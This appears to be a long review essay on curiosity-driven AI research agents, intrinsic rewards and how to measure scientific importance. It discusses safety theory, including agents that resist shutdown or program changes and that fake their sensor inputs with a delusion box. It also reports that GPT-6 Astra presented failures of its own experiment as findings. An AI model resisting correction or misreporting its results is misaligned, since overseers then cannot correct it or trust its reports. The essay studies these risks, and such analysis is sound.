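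- Among the rest, it picks the hypothesis least similar in meaning to those it has already tested.
- It removes near-duplicates during the search, where the first version had removed them only at the end.

Each rule rejects some claims that the others would accept. If the system has just found that large fish evolve faster than small ones, the claim that they do not is about as different from older findings as the first claim was. The similarity rule might therefore select it, but the belief rule would discard it.

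With all three changes, runs of 500 hypotheses on five datasets produced 30.6% more of the remaining surprises than the original search, or about 41 more per run. Removing duplicates during the search accounts for roughly half of that gain. The other two changes have a built-in advantage on this measure, because the same model both filters and scores the hypotheses, reading the same number of earlier findings each time. The experts judged only hypotheses from the original system, so nobody has shown that people would find the new surprises less predictable. The filter may also discard hypotheses that should be tested again because the evidence on them conflicts.

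### Sampling and investigating

The follow-up gives some support to a broader criticism by Amayuelas and colleagues, who argue that current language-model agents explore by sampling rather than investigating. During use, a language model is a fixed function from input text to probabilities for the next word, and nothing the agent observes changes that function. Raising the randomness of its output, generating many answers, searching a tree of ideas or retrieving documents changes only the function's input or how the system samples from it. Some methods that their designers call curious reward the model for how unusual its own text is, which involves no question about the world.

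Suppose two agents study a new material. One generates many hypotheses, tests them in arbitrary order and adds the failures to its notes. The other keeps several competing hypotheses, works out what each predicts for every possible experiment, runs the most informative one and revises its hypotheses. Amayuelas and colleagues would call only the second agent curious. They list five requirements for curiosity and suggest tests for four of them. Outsiders could apply these tests without inspecting how the agent works.

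| Requirement | Suggested test |
|---|---|
| Predict how the world will respond to its actions | Record its predictions before it acts, and score them |
| Improve those predictions from what it observes during the task | Compare its errors on new cases with those of an agent that made no such observations |
| Choose actions for what it expects to learn | Offer equally useful actions, and see whether it prefers the informative one only while the intrinsic reward is on |
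| Keep the improvement after the observations have left its context, the text it can read at once | Clear the context, then the stored memory too. The improvement should survive only the first |
| Choose for itself what to investigate | None |

Only open-ended inquiry needs the fifth.

One reply is that a language model does learn from its context, because its predictions improve as it reads more observations. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this can meet the first two requirements. But better predictions alone do not make an agent choose informative actions, and the improvement disappears when the observations no longer fit in the context. Another reply is that agents with tools already run commands and see what happens. Amayuelas and colleagues answer that interaction is not enough, and cite a study in which agents discovered useful information in their environment but failed to act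 on it. A third reply is that reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. But standard methods do this in training, which is too early to help an agent revise its ideas during an investigation.

Amayuelas and colleagues do not require changes to the weights for an agent to count as curious. The predictive part can be a set of written hypotheses outside the language model, as in WorldLLM, which they say meets all four requirements for a given subject. WorldLLM did best with prediction error as its reward. A version based on learning progress did worse because progress was hard to estimate. Amayuelas and colleagues conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity in agents whose relevant workings are hidden inside a network.

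They also view AutoDiscovery favourably. It chooses what to do next based on what it expects to learn, and of the systems they discuss it comes closest to choosing its own questions, though only within datasets that people supply. The follow-up suggests that the original version fell short on the second requirement because it used earlier results to write new hypotheses but not to predict whether they were true. Retrieving 25 earlier findings fixed much of this without changing the model, so a good set of notes may be enough for runs of a few hundred hypotheses. Amayuelas and colleagues expect notes to become inadequate at larger scales, since the model can read only so many at once, but that is untested here.

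### Choosing experiments for a given score

An agent may fall short of these requirements and still choose experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data for a language model. The model under test only described experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each problem had a numerical score to improve and a limit of 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, with at least two working on each problem under the same limits. They used the best human attempt as the standard.

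If an expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. Models are also getting better at forecasting results, the first of the five requirements. On 1,173 past experiments, they had closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the smallest error that randomness allows.

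Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, but TasteVal doesn't test the first of these because people supply the problems. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score and told the models only that one existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with so few problems, and the experts had been able to see the score, so the comparison is unfair to the models. Still, the drops suggest that much of the models' skill depends on having a clear measure of success, which an agent lacks when it chooses its own problem.

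None of the 540 model submissions that the researchers classified contained a major component new to the literature. Neither did the human experts' submissions, so this is no evidence that people are more inventive under these conditions. The experts were better at judging results. The strongest ones first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

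Models show a similar weakness on tasks without a simple score. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on first attempts, and they struggled to pick out the key findings. This does not contradict TasteVal, because choosing the next experiment to raise a known score is a different skill from recognizing which of many results matter.

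*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A reward for surprise could make such mistakes more common, because a fault in an experiment can change a model's beliefs as much as a discovery does. The chemists with the droplet robot checked for such faults before they treated the loss of fast droplets as a real effect. AutoDiscovery's review step might catch such a fault, but the language model that designed the experiment also reviews it.

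## Whether a strong drive for knowledge is safe

A research agent that analyses hurricane records can waste computing time, but it can hardly hurt anyone. A much more capable agent with the same kind of reward might run experiments in the real world, where they could harm people. Leaving human goals out of the reward removes some familiar dangers, since the agent has no instructions to misinterpret and gains nothing by flattering a judge. But its safety still depends on what it would do to learn more. The most exact answers come from mathematical studies of idealized agents with unlimited computing power.

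### An agent that gains nothing from false observations

Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* proposed an agent whose only aim is to explore its world completely, so it needs no teacher. In 2011, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* compared it with three other agents in a world with a "delusion box". This is any device that lets an agent replace its sensor input with observations it chooses, as a robot might by reprogramming its camera.

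| Agent | What it maximizes | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | A reward signal that arrives with its observations | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeker | Reaching a goal defined by its observations | Fakes those observations |
| Predictor | Correct predictions of its next observation | Feeds itself a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeker | The prior probability of the worlds it has ruled out | Does not use it consistently |

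The knowledge-seeker's utility is

u(h) = −ρ(h),

where h is everything the agent has done and observed, and ρ(h) is the total prior probability of all the worlds that would have produced those observations. Suppose the agent starts with 100 equally likely worlds. Ten of them contain a delusion box and differ only in what lies outside it. If the agent feeds itself false observations, those ten worlds all look the same, so its utility can never rise above −0.10. By observing the real world, it can rule out nine of them and reach −0.01.

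Ring and Orseau argue for this but don't prove it. Their argument applies to an agent that already knows how its world works, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general AI.

### Learning about the world without chasing noise

This first knowledge-seeker only works properly in a world without randomness. In a random world, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) explains, it gets distracted by noise. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, therefore defined a version that seeks information about which world it is in. The two agents maximize

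entropy-seeking value = −Σ ξ(e) × log₂ ξ(e)

information-seeking value = Σ w(ν) × ν(e) × log₂(ν(e) / ξ(e)).

Here e is a possible series of future observations, w(ν) is the agent's current probability that ν is the true world, and ν(e) is the probability of e in that world. The agent's overall prediction, ξ(e), is the average of ν(e) over all worlds. The second sum, which runs over both worlds and observations, is the expected information gain when the chosen unknown is the whole world.

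Suppose an agent can either toss a fair coin or pull a lever. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it is in a world where the lever turns on a light, and a 10% chance that it is in one where the lever does nothing. The outcome of the coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and the outcome of the lever 0.47 bits, so the entropy-seeker tosses the coin, whereas the information-seeker pulls the lever because only the lever's outcome reveals which world it is in.

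Orseau and colleagues mainly consider an agent that gives some probability to every world a computer program could simulate, and more to worlds with shorter programs. They show that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take. It also avoids actions that lead to traps it cannot escape, presumably because it would have little left to learn inside one.

### Staying alive to keep learning

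Avoiding self-deception and traps protects the agent's knowledge, but not necessarily people. Ring and Orseau also considered worlds that can rewrite the agent's program. There, the reinforcement learner behaves like an agent whose only aim is survival, because it can collect the maximum reward from the delusion box as long as nothing changes its code. The knowledge-seeker gains nothing from surviving without learning, but it still has to prevent changes to its program to keep choosing actions intelligently.

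People may want to correct the agent's program or switch it off. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe self-preservation and control over one's surroundings, including the people in them, as useful for achieving almost any goal. An agent that wants only knowledge has these incentives too, so it may have a reason to resist being shut down even if it has no interest in harming anyone.

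### Why trying everything ends badly

Exploration itself can also be dangerous. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, drop this assumption and study agents with a very strong guarantee. In every environment that a computer could simulate, with probability 1,

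V*(h) − V(h) → 0

as time passes. V(h) is the future reward the agent can expect after history h, giving less weight to later rewards, and V*(h) is the most that any agent could expect from the same position. An agent stuck in a trap can satisfy this, because nobody else could do better from inside the trap.

They also assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to nearly maximal reward forever. They then prove that, for any event, the agent will either cause or encounter it, or lose all recurring, recognizable opportunities that offer at least some fixed probability of bringing it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or, as Cohen and colleagues put it, incapacitated. They argue that a real-world agent that cannot even destroy itself must have lost much of its normal ability to act.

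The proof begins by supposing that the agent has tried some course of action ten times and never tries it again. Another possible environment looks exactly the same so far, but gives maximal reward forever after the eleventh attempt. The guarantee covers that environment too, and the agent cannot tell the two apart, so it must try again. The same applies after every later attempt. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most

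(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the risk is one in a thousand per attempt, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts and about a 0.005% chance of surviving 10,000.

One of the researchers wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. He never tested it, but an agent with this kind of optimality eventually would. The theorem covers any event that would show up in the agent's observations, including an explosion that kills bystanders. It does not establish how soon the event would happen.

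The theorem concerns agents that maximize a reward, so it does not contradict the finding that a pure knowledge-seeker avoids traps. But Inq, which meets the theorem's conditions, explores by maximizing expected information gain. BayesExp explores the same way, but its reward approaches the optimum only on average over time, and Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker theorem for such agents. Both agents explore in bursts of limited length, so they may undervalue what they could have learned later. A pure knowledge-seeker has a reason to be more careful with itself, but not with people, because an action that destroys a city is not a trap if the agent can go on learning afterwards.

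The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. For example, AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable environments, may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk. Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose its next action. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never defers to it. Its exploration is only as safe as the mentor's choices, so with a human mentor it relies on human judgement about which risks to take.

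### Experiments that harm their subjects

Expected information gain measures how much an experiment is expected to reveal, without counting harm to its subjects. Suppose a chemical is equally likely to be poisonous or harmless to people. Testing it on cells gives the right answer 80% of the time, and giving it to people gives the right answer 99% of the time. The expected gains are 0.28 bits and 0.92 bits, so an agent that maximizes expected information gain would give it to people. Designers can subtract a penalty for harm, but the penalty builds a human goal back into the drive.

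Experiments also use up materials, energy and space. Some of this use matters to the agent because it limits later experiments. If the materials would otherwise have gone to people, the formula counts only what the agent could have learned from the materials.

### Musk's plan for a curious AI

In 2023, Elon Musk proposed making curiosity the basis of AI safety at his new company, xAI. He argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity, because a world with humans is more interesting than one without them, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Musk preferred this to programming in a morality, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. Schmidhuber has said similar things about curious machines.

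This argument has some merit, because an information-seeking agent loses a chance to learn if it destroys something it has not yet studied. It also has no reason to make the world simpler, unlike an agent rewarded for correct predictions.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. He argued that a curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than happiness, or might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. Its interest in happy humans would also fade, just as scientists have made colonies of very happy rats, learned what happened, and gone back to less pleasant experiments.

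Intrinsic rewards make this objection stronger. Learning progress and compression progress fall to zero once a system has learned what it can, so it would have a reason to protect people only while it could still learn from them. Even then, the AI might learn using fewer resources from simulations than from a living society. It might also be curious about the wrong things. Alexander imagines it finding fingerprints more complex than human food culture and growing a trillion fingers in vats.

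Alexander also doubts that anyone could build such an AI. If developers reward behaviour that looks curious, the AI may learn some other aim that produces the same behaviour in training. For example, it might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and eventually empty the solar system to be certain. Writing information gain directly into the reward would avoid this mistake, because the agent would earn reward for learning, not for being certain. But Alexander expects most formal definitions of curiosity to have a boring "superstimulus" that satisfies them better than anything people care about. Noise is the simplest example, and the information-seeker is immune to it, but Yudkowsky's encrypting machine shows that other measures of learning have less obvious superstimuli.

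Alexander suggests making AI follow orders first, because people could then tell it to be curious and later tell it to stop. They might be unable to stop an AI that cares only about curiosity. Choosing curiosity as the AI's only goal is also a decision one person makes for everyone, even though Musk wanted to avoid imposing anyone's morality.

*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that Musk's related plan for "truth-seeking" AI has already gone wrong. After xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The incident shows how hard it is to give an AI an exact aim through instructions, but it did not test an intrinsic reward.

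### Keeping the score without the acting

Bengio and colleagues propose a system called Scientist AI, designed to understand the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. The system would not pursue goals of its own and would have very limited ways to affect the world.

The 2025 proposal uses expected information gain to choose experiments. A separate network, the experiment generator, proposes experiments at random, favoring those that would reveal more about which theories are right. Computing the gain exactly for every experiment would take too long, so another network learns to estimate it from simulated examples. To make an example, the system picks an experiment and a relevant theory, then draws a result as if that theory were true. People carry out or simulate the proposed experiments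 and add the results to the data, and the cycle repeats.

In the poison example, a generator that proposes experiments with probability proportional to their information gain would propose the test on people 77% of the time. The score still doesn't account for harm, so Bengio and colleagues have Scientist AI also work as a guardrail. It estimates how likely a proposal is to violate any plausible reading of a safety rule and rejects the proposal if the risk is too high. People would have to supply the rule and decide how much risk to accept. They would also have to carry out the experiment, so they could still refuse.

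A system that only answers questions can still affect the world through the people who use its answers. Bengio and colleagues warn that such a system, if rewarded for long-term accuracy, might try to make the world more predictable. When it designs experiments, it might also look for ways to tamper with the sources of its information gain. They suggest excluding such tampering from the experiments it may consider, and having it reason about a hypothetical world that its own computations cannot affect.

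Booth (2025), in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, reported that Yoshua Bengio, the lead author of the proposal, had launched a nonprofit called LawZero to develop Scientist AI. Its formal safety case, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, requires "consequence-invariant" training. This means that developers train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. They prove that

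probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would cause a specified harm with more than an accepted probability. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones that are about equally far from the training target. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

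The inequality is a theorem, but the claim that C and R are small depends on further arguments. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, which are unlikely to arise by chance and which training never rewards. The safety case does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or agents that people build on the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) reports that the researchers have proposed experiments to test their assumptions.

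Consequence invariance rules out most of the intrinsic rewards used in active exploration, at least for the predictor. If the predictor's reward depended on how much it learned from experiments it had recommended, it could get more reward by influencing which experiments people ran. Under the safety case, developers can use new results only as ordinary data when they train a later version.

In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues go further and say that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over them and does not look for an experiment to decide between them. They also say that the system has no urge to settle such questions by acting on the world, and that users cannot give it one. These claims fit the 2025 proposal only if the experiment generator is a separate tool that people choose to use.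 Information gain then helps people rank experiments, but it does not drive the system to do research.

People could undo this separation. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to reach a goal and giving it the results of each action. A self-driving laboratory that automatically ran every experiment it proposed and returned the results would come close to making it an agent with knowledge as its goal.

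## Whether any of these scores measures scientific importance

A score is useful only if it tends to place important questions near the top, whether a system acts on the score itself or only uses it to rank experiments for people. Checking this requires some idea of what makes a question important. On one view, importance depends on the structure of the world, so a machine with no interest in people could recognize it. On the opposing view, a discovery is important only to someone, because of what they want or wonder about.

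### Facts that turn up again

Henri Poincaré, a French mathematician and physicist, defended a version of the first view in 1908 in reply to Leo Tolstoy, who thought that science for its own sake made no sense. Tolstoy argued that nobody can learn every fact, so people should choose the facts that make them morally better rather than follow idle curiosity, which might lead them to count ladybirds. Poincaré agreed that scientists have to choose, but thought they had another guide. He believed the most interesting facts are those that people can use many times, because they are likely to turn up again.

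Poincaré asked us to imagine a world with 60 billion chemical elements instead of about 60, all equally common. Every new pebble would almost certainly consist of something unknown, and nothing learned from earlier pebbles would help. Science is possible because our world is not like that. Poincaré advised starting with simple facts, because a complicated fact depends on many circumstances that rarely occur together again. Once a rule is well established, we learn nothing from further cases that obey it, so scientists should look where the rule is most likely to fail, such as very far away or very long ago.

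Learning progress falls to zero in the same way once a system has learned a rule. Poincaré also remarked that a small physics book covers a huge number of past experiments, and a thousand times as many possible ones whose results are known in advance. This is close to Schmidhuber's idea that a great theory is a great compression. According to a review in American Scientist, the physicist Richard Feynman used a similar standard, judging a problem important if its solution also shed unexpected light on other problems.

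Poincaré did not think anyone could turn his standard into a formula. He believed mathematicians pick out promising ideas by a sense of beauty, using rules too delicate to state. He also wondered whether ideas seem beautiful because they suit the human mind, in which case a different mind might choose other facts. Herrmann and Schmidhuber likewise treat interest as a relation between an object and what a particular learner already knows, though they think all general intelligences might eventually share one conception of it.

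### How compressible human mathematics is

Mathematics is a good test case because the rules of logic allow endless valid deductions, and people care about hardly any of them. *Compression is all you need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) argues that the deductions people care about are the ones that definitions can shorten.

Aksenov and colleagues start their model from ordinary numbers. Writing 999,999 takes 999,999 symbols if the only symbol is for one. Adding five symbols, for 10, 100 and so on up to 100,000, reduces that to 54, nine of each kind. Five abbreviations can shorten the number this much because the order of the ones does not matter. For strings of letters, where order does matter, they prove that even a much larger set of abbreviations cannot shorten every string by more than a fixed factor.

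To find out which case mathematics resembles, they analysed MathLib, a library of about 460,000 definitions, theorems and other entries in the proof-checking language Lean. They measured how long each entry is as written, and how long it would be with every term replaced by its definition, down to basic symbols. They also counted the layers of definitions beneath it. Entries are typically about 50 to 120 words and symbols long as written, however many layers lie beneath them, but their full length roughly doubles with each layer. The longest entry would expand to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. This pattern fits the model based on numbers and not the one based on strings.

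The result shows that the human mathematics in this library is highly compressible. It is weaker evidence that compressibility separates wanted from unwanted mathematics, because the researchers had no sample of unwanted mathematics. They argue that most unwanted mathematics resists compression, citing logical formulas that can never be true. Computer scientists expect even the shortest proof that a typical large formula of this kind can never be true to be exponentially long.

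But pointless definitions can produce the same pattern as MathLib. Suppose a program defines x₁ as x₀ + x₀, x₂ as x₁ + x₁, and so on. Every definition is equally short, but the fully expanded length doubles with each layer. After 300 layers, the last term stands for about 2 × 10⁹⁰ copies of x₀, although the program has only added something to itself 300 times.

Aksenov and colleagues also propose two scores to guide AI systems that explore mathematics:

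taste = full length / length as written

interest = length of the proof as written / length of the statement as written.

Both the taste score and the interest score can favour trivial entries. MathLib contains an abbreviation of only seven words and symbols that expands to 10⁴⁸ basic symbols, so its taste score is enormous. The interest score is high for short statements with long proofs, such as Fermat's Last Theorem. But it is also high for the statement that a formal system contains no proof of a contradiction shorter than k symbols. A few symbols can describe a gigantic k, while the proof's length must grow at least as fast as the square root of k. The researchers concede that few people would find such a theorem very interesting on its own, and anyone can produce another by changing k.

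They suggest correcting this with a version of PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. An imaginary walker moves from each theorem to the results it relies on, and sometimes jumps to another entry, preferring those with high scores. The more often the walker visits a result, the higher it ranks, so a lemma gets credit for supporting many high-scoring theorems. The walker could still spend most of its time on a few entries with enormous scores, and the researchers expect the method to need careful tuning. They have not yet compared any of their scores with mathematicians' judgements of what is interesting.

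### Why an accurate map does not say what to map

In *Unacceptable Images*, the first chapter of his 2001 book *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher accepts that science discovers truths about nature but denies that it has a single aim which places it above moral and political concerns. Later in the book, he argues that the importance of a truth depends on the interests of the people looking for it. Longino (2022), in *Science and the Common Good*, describes this rejection of any single standard as his main departure from his earlier views.

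Kitcher compares science with mapmaking. *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science* (Brown, 2010) illustrates the comparison with a subway map, an election map and a map of hills and valleys. All three can be accurate, but none can replace the others, because each leaves out what its users do not need. Kitcher thinks no atlas could serve every purpose. A scientist who knows how to find truths still has to decide which ones to look for, just as a mapmaker has to decide what to map.

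Several standards of importance that do not mention human interests have problems. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, considers the standard that a truth is important if it helps people discover more truths. A truth that helps someone catalogue trivia would then be important too. If only important further truths count, the standard is circular. Feynman's standard has the same weakness. Counting the truths an inquiry leads to does not help either, because almost any inquiry can lead to infinitely many.

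Compression progress partly answers this question, since a finite record has a definite length and the bits saved are easy to compare. But a bit saved in describing a planet's position counts the same as a bit saved in describing an office's layout, so somebody has to choose which records to include, just as Kitcher's mapmaker has to choose what to put on the map.

In Kitcher's account, most questions get their importance from other questions. Magnus gives the example of early research on whether syphilis varied with climate and season. The question mattered because it might reveal the cause of the disease, and it stopped mattering once researchers found the bacterium. Such links eventually end either in a practical goal, such as health, or in something people are simply curious about, such as what dinosaurs were like.

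Brown objects that natural curiosity is a weak basis for the importance of science. Kitcher rejects other accounts by asking what would be so valuable about the knowledge they recommend, but has little to say when asked the same question about dinosaurs. The Carnegie Council's book review *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2002) also finds the appeal to curiosity slightly circular, because it amounts to saying that people are interested in what seems interesting to them. Kitcher's account allows for a machine with its own interests, whose questions would be important to the machine but not necessarily to anyone else.

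### A rare cure and a table of digits

Suppose 40 people with a rare disease take part in a trial. The 20 who receive a new drug recover, and the other 20 die. Recording who recovered takes at most 40 bits, so discovering that the drug works cannot save more than that on this record. Now suppose a table of a million random-looking digits takes up about 3.3 million bits, until someone discovers that a 1,000-bit program can generate it. That discovery saves over 80,000 times as many bits, though the digits may be of no use to anyone.

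| Standard | Cure for the rare disease | Rule behind the table |
|---|---|---|
| Bits saved | Low | Very high |
| Likely to recur (Poincaré) | Low | Low, if the rule applies to nothing else |
| Human interests (Kitcher) | High | Low, unless someone needs the digits |

The drug would score much higher on compression if its mechanism also explained many other diseases, because that would save far more bits. Some drugs do have such a mechanism, but the patients would want the cure even if nobody ever understood it. Krenn and Champion describe a similar case in physics, in which a program designed more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that should, in theory, be more sensitive than existing designs. After studying them for half a year, the researchers still could not find the general idea that made them work.

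Poincaré's standard handles the table better, but it ranks a rare disease low because such a disease by definition seldom recurs. Kitcher's standard gives the expected answer in both cases but does worse when people's interests are shortsighted. Poincaré pointed out that if eighteenth-century scientists had dismissed electricity as a mere curiosity, nobody in the twentieth century would have had the telegraph. Kitcher's ideal research agenda is the one people would choose after learning about one another's needs and hearing from experts, but no eighteenth-century expert could have promised them a telegraph.

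### Over 4,000 rated ideas

Krenn and Champion want computable standards for interest, surprise and understanding that would apply to both people and machines. As evidence that these can be computed, they cite Chef Watson, an IBM program that invented recipes by looking for dishes that were both novel and pleasant. It measured novelty by Bayesian surprise but estimated pleasantness from people's ratings of flavours, so half of its score depended on human taste.

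One source of evidence on scientific interest is SciMuse, a system that proposes research projects to particular scientists. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) built a network of 123,128 scientific concepts, linking those that appear together in any of 58 million papers. They then gave the language model GPT-4 the titles of recent papers by two researchers, usually with two concepts from their work, and it proposed a joint project. One of the two researchers rated the proposal from 1 ("not interesting") to 5 ("very interesting"). The raters were 110 research group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a large German research organization.

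They gave 4,451 ratings, averaging 2.40. The most common rating was 1, which 37% of the ideas received, while 25% received a 4 or 5. How the system chose concepts made little difference.

| Concepts given to GPT-4 | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A pair likely to attract many citations | 2.35 | 23.3% |
| A random pair | 2.45 | 25.2% |
| None | 2.41 | 26.2% |

The difference between the first two averages could be due to chance, but there is no sign that predicting citations helped. Several features of the network correlated with predicted citations and interest in opposite directions. For example, ideas based on much-cited concepts had higher predicted citations but lower ratings.

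Ratings also tended to be higher when the concepts had fewer links and when the two researchers worked in similar fields. These correlations were weak, at most about 0.22 in size, and the one with similar fields may only mean that people prefer ideas close to their own work. A small neural network trained on such features picked out highly rated ideas somewhat better than chance. Among the five ideas it ranked highest, about 49% were rated 4 or 5, compared with 24% of all the ideas it could choose from. GPT-4o, which was given no ratings, reached 46%.

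Krenn and Champion say they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. The study could not fully settle this because only one person rated each idea, so we don't know how much experts would have agreed. Gu and Krenn also asked only whether an idea deserved further thought, and they point out that an important idea can be too obvious to be interesting. AutoDiscovery's raters judged both interest and usefulness, and they rated surprising findings no higher on either.

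People's ideas scored about as low as the machines' did, so the low average does not show that machines are especially bad at having ideas. Gu and Krenn asked seven doctoral students to write similar proposals, with ten minutes for each. Six group leaders in physics-related fields then rated the ideas without knowing which came from people. The average ratings were 2.47 for the students, 2.50 for GPT-4 and 2.58 for the newer GPT-5.2, and these differences are small enough to be chance. However, even a program that predicted such ratings perfectly would be a model of human taste, while Krenn and Champion are looking for a standard independent of humans.

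### Basic questions and applied ones

A possible compromise is that intrinsic rewards can find fruitful questions in basic research but cannot rank applied ones. Poincaré's example of measuring a curve supports this. Someone with a practical aim measures only the points they need, while a scientist who wants to know the whole curve spreads measurements along it, so the result can serve purposes that nobody had in mind. When nobody knows what knowledge will be for, a general law is more likely to be useful than an isolated fact, and compression progress favours general laws. If people already want something specific, such as a cure or a stronger glue, the value of information is a better guide.

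The division is less clean in practice. The research on syphilis and climate was both a study of how a disease behaves and part of the search for a treatment. High scores are unreliable in basic research too, since theorems about gigantic values of k can score highly despite being very far from any application. The compromise works better as a rule for discarding questions. A regularity that occurs in only one place, helps to predict nothing else and has no practical use is probably safe to ignore, but a high score is not enough to show that a question matters.

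Intrinsic rewards also cannot determine how much basic research is worth. Kitcher recalls that the United States Congress funded the Human Genome Project at about the time it refused to fund the superconducting supercollider, a machine for studying the smallest constituents of matter. The supercollider would have cost roughly ten times as much. Even a perfect estimate of the bits each project would save could not have settled whether Congress should spend the money on either of them or on hospitals.

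### What a historical test would need

Researchers could test these scores on the past by giving a system only what people knew at some date and seeing whether it chooses well. *The Free Press Journal* reported that DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a similar-sounding test of whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

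This would be a very hard test of reasoning, but the people running it would already have chosen the question. Physicists in 1911 had many other puzzles, including the structure of the atom and superconductivity, which had just been discovered. To test the system's choice of question, the people running the test would have to give it the same records without mentioning gravity and see what it decided to work on.

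A system seeking compression progress might well have chosen a problem other than gravity. The best-known failure of Newton's theory was a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, and explaining it would have saved very few bits. The discrepancy would have carried more weight under Poincaré's advice to look for exceptions to established rules. Einstein came to the problem mainly because Newton's gravity conflicted with his own special theory of relativity, and a score based only on recorded observations would have missed that conflict.

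A fair test of choosing questions would need at least:

- training data with nothing written after the chosen date, and no selection of older documents by people who know what happened later
- many open questions, including ones that led nowhere, and a budget too small to pursue them all
- a measure of how important each question turned out to be
- comparisons with random choice and with what scientists chose at the time, repeated for many dates and fields, since one good choice out of 20 could be luck

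Importance is the hardest to measure. Historians know what came of the questions people pursued, but a neglected question might have led to something better. Citations, prizes and textbooks also reflect what people cared about, so a test based on them would measure agreement with human interests. A supporter of compression could instead count how many bits each answer saved in compressing later data, but that would assume that compression measures importance, which is the claim being tested.

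Krenn and Champion suggest testing different rules for doing science in simulated worlds and comparing the resulting discoveries. Unlike historians, researchers could rerun the same world to see what a neglected question would have led to. They would still need a way to score the discoveries, and Krenn and Champion warn that a system might learn to exploit the score. The researchers would also have written the world's laws themselves and have to decide which of those laws count as major discoveries.
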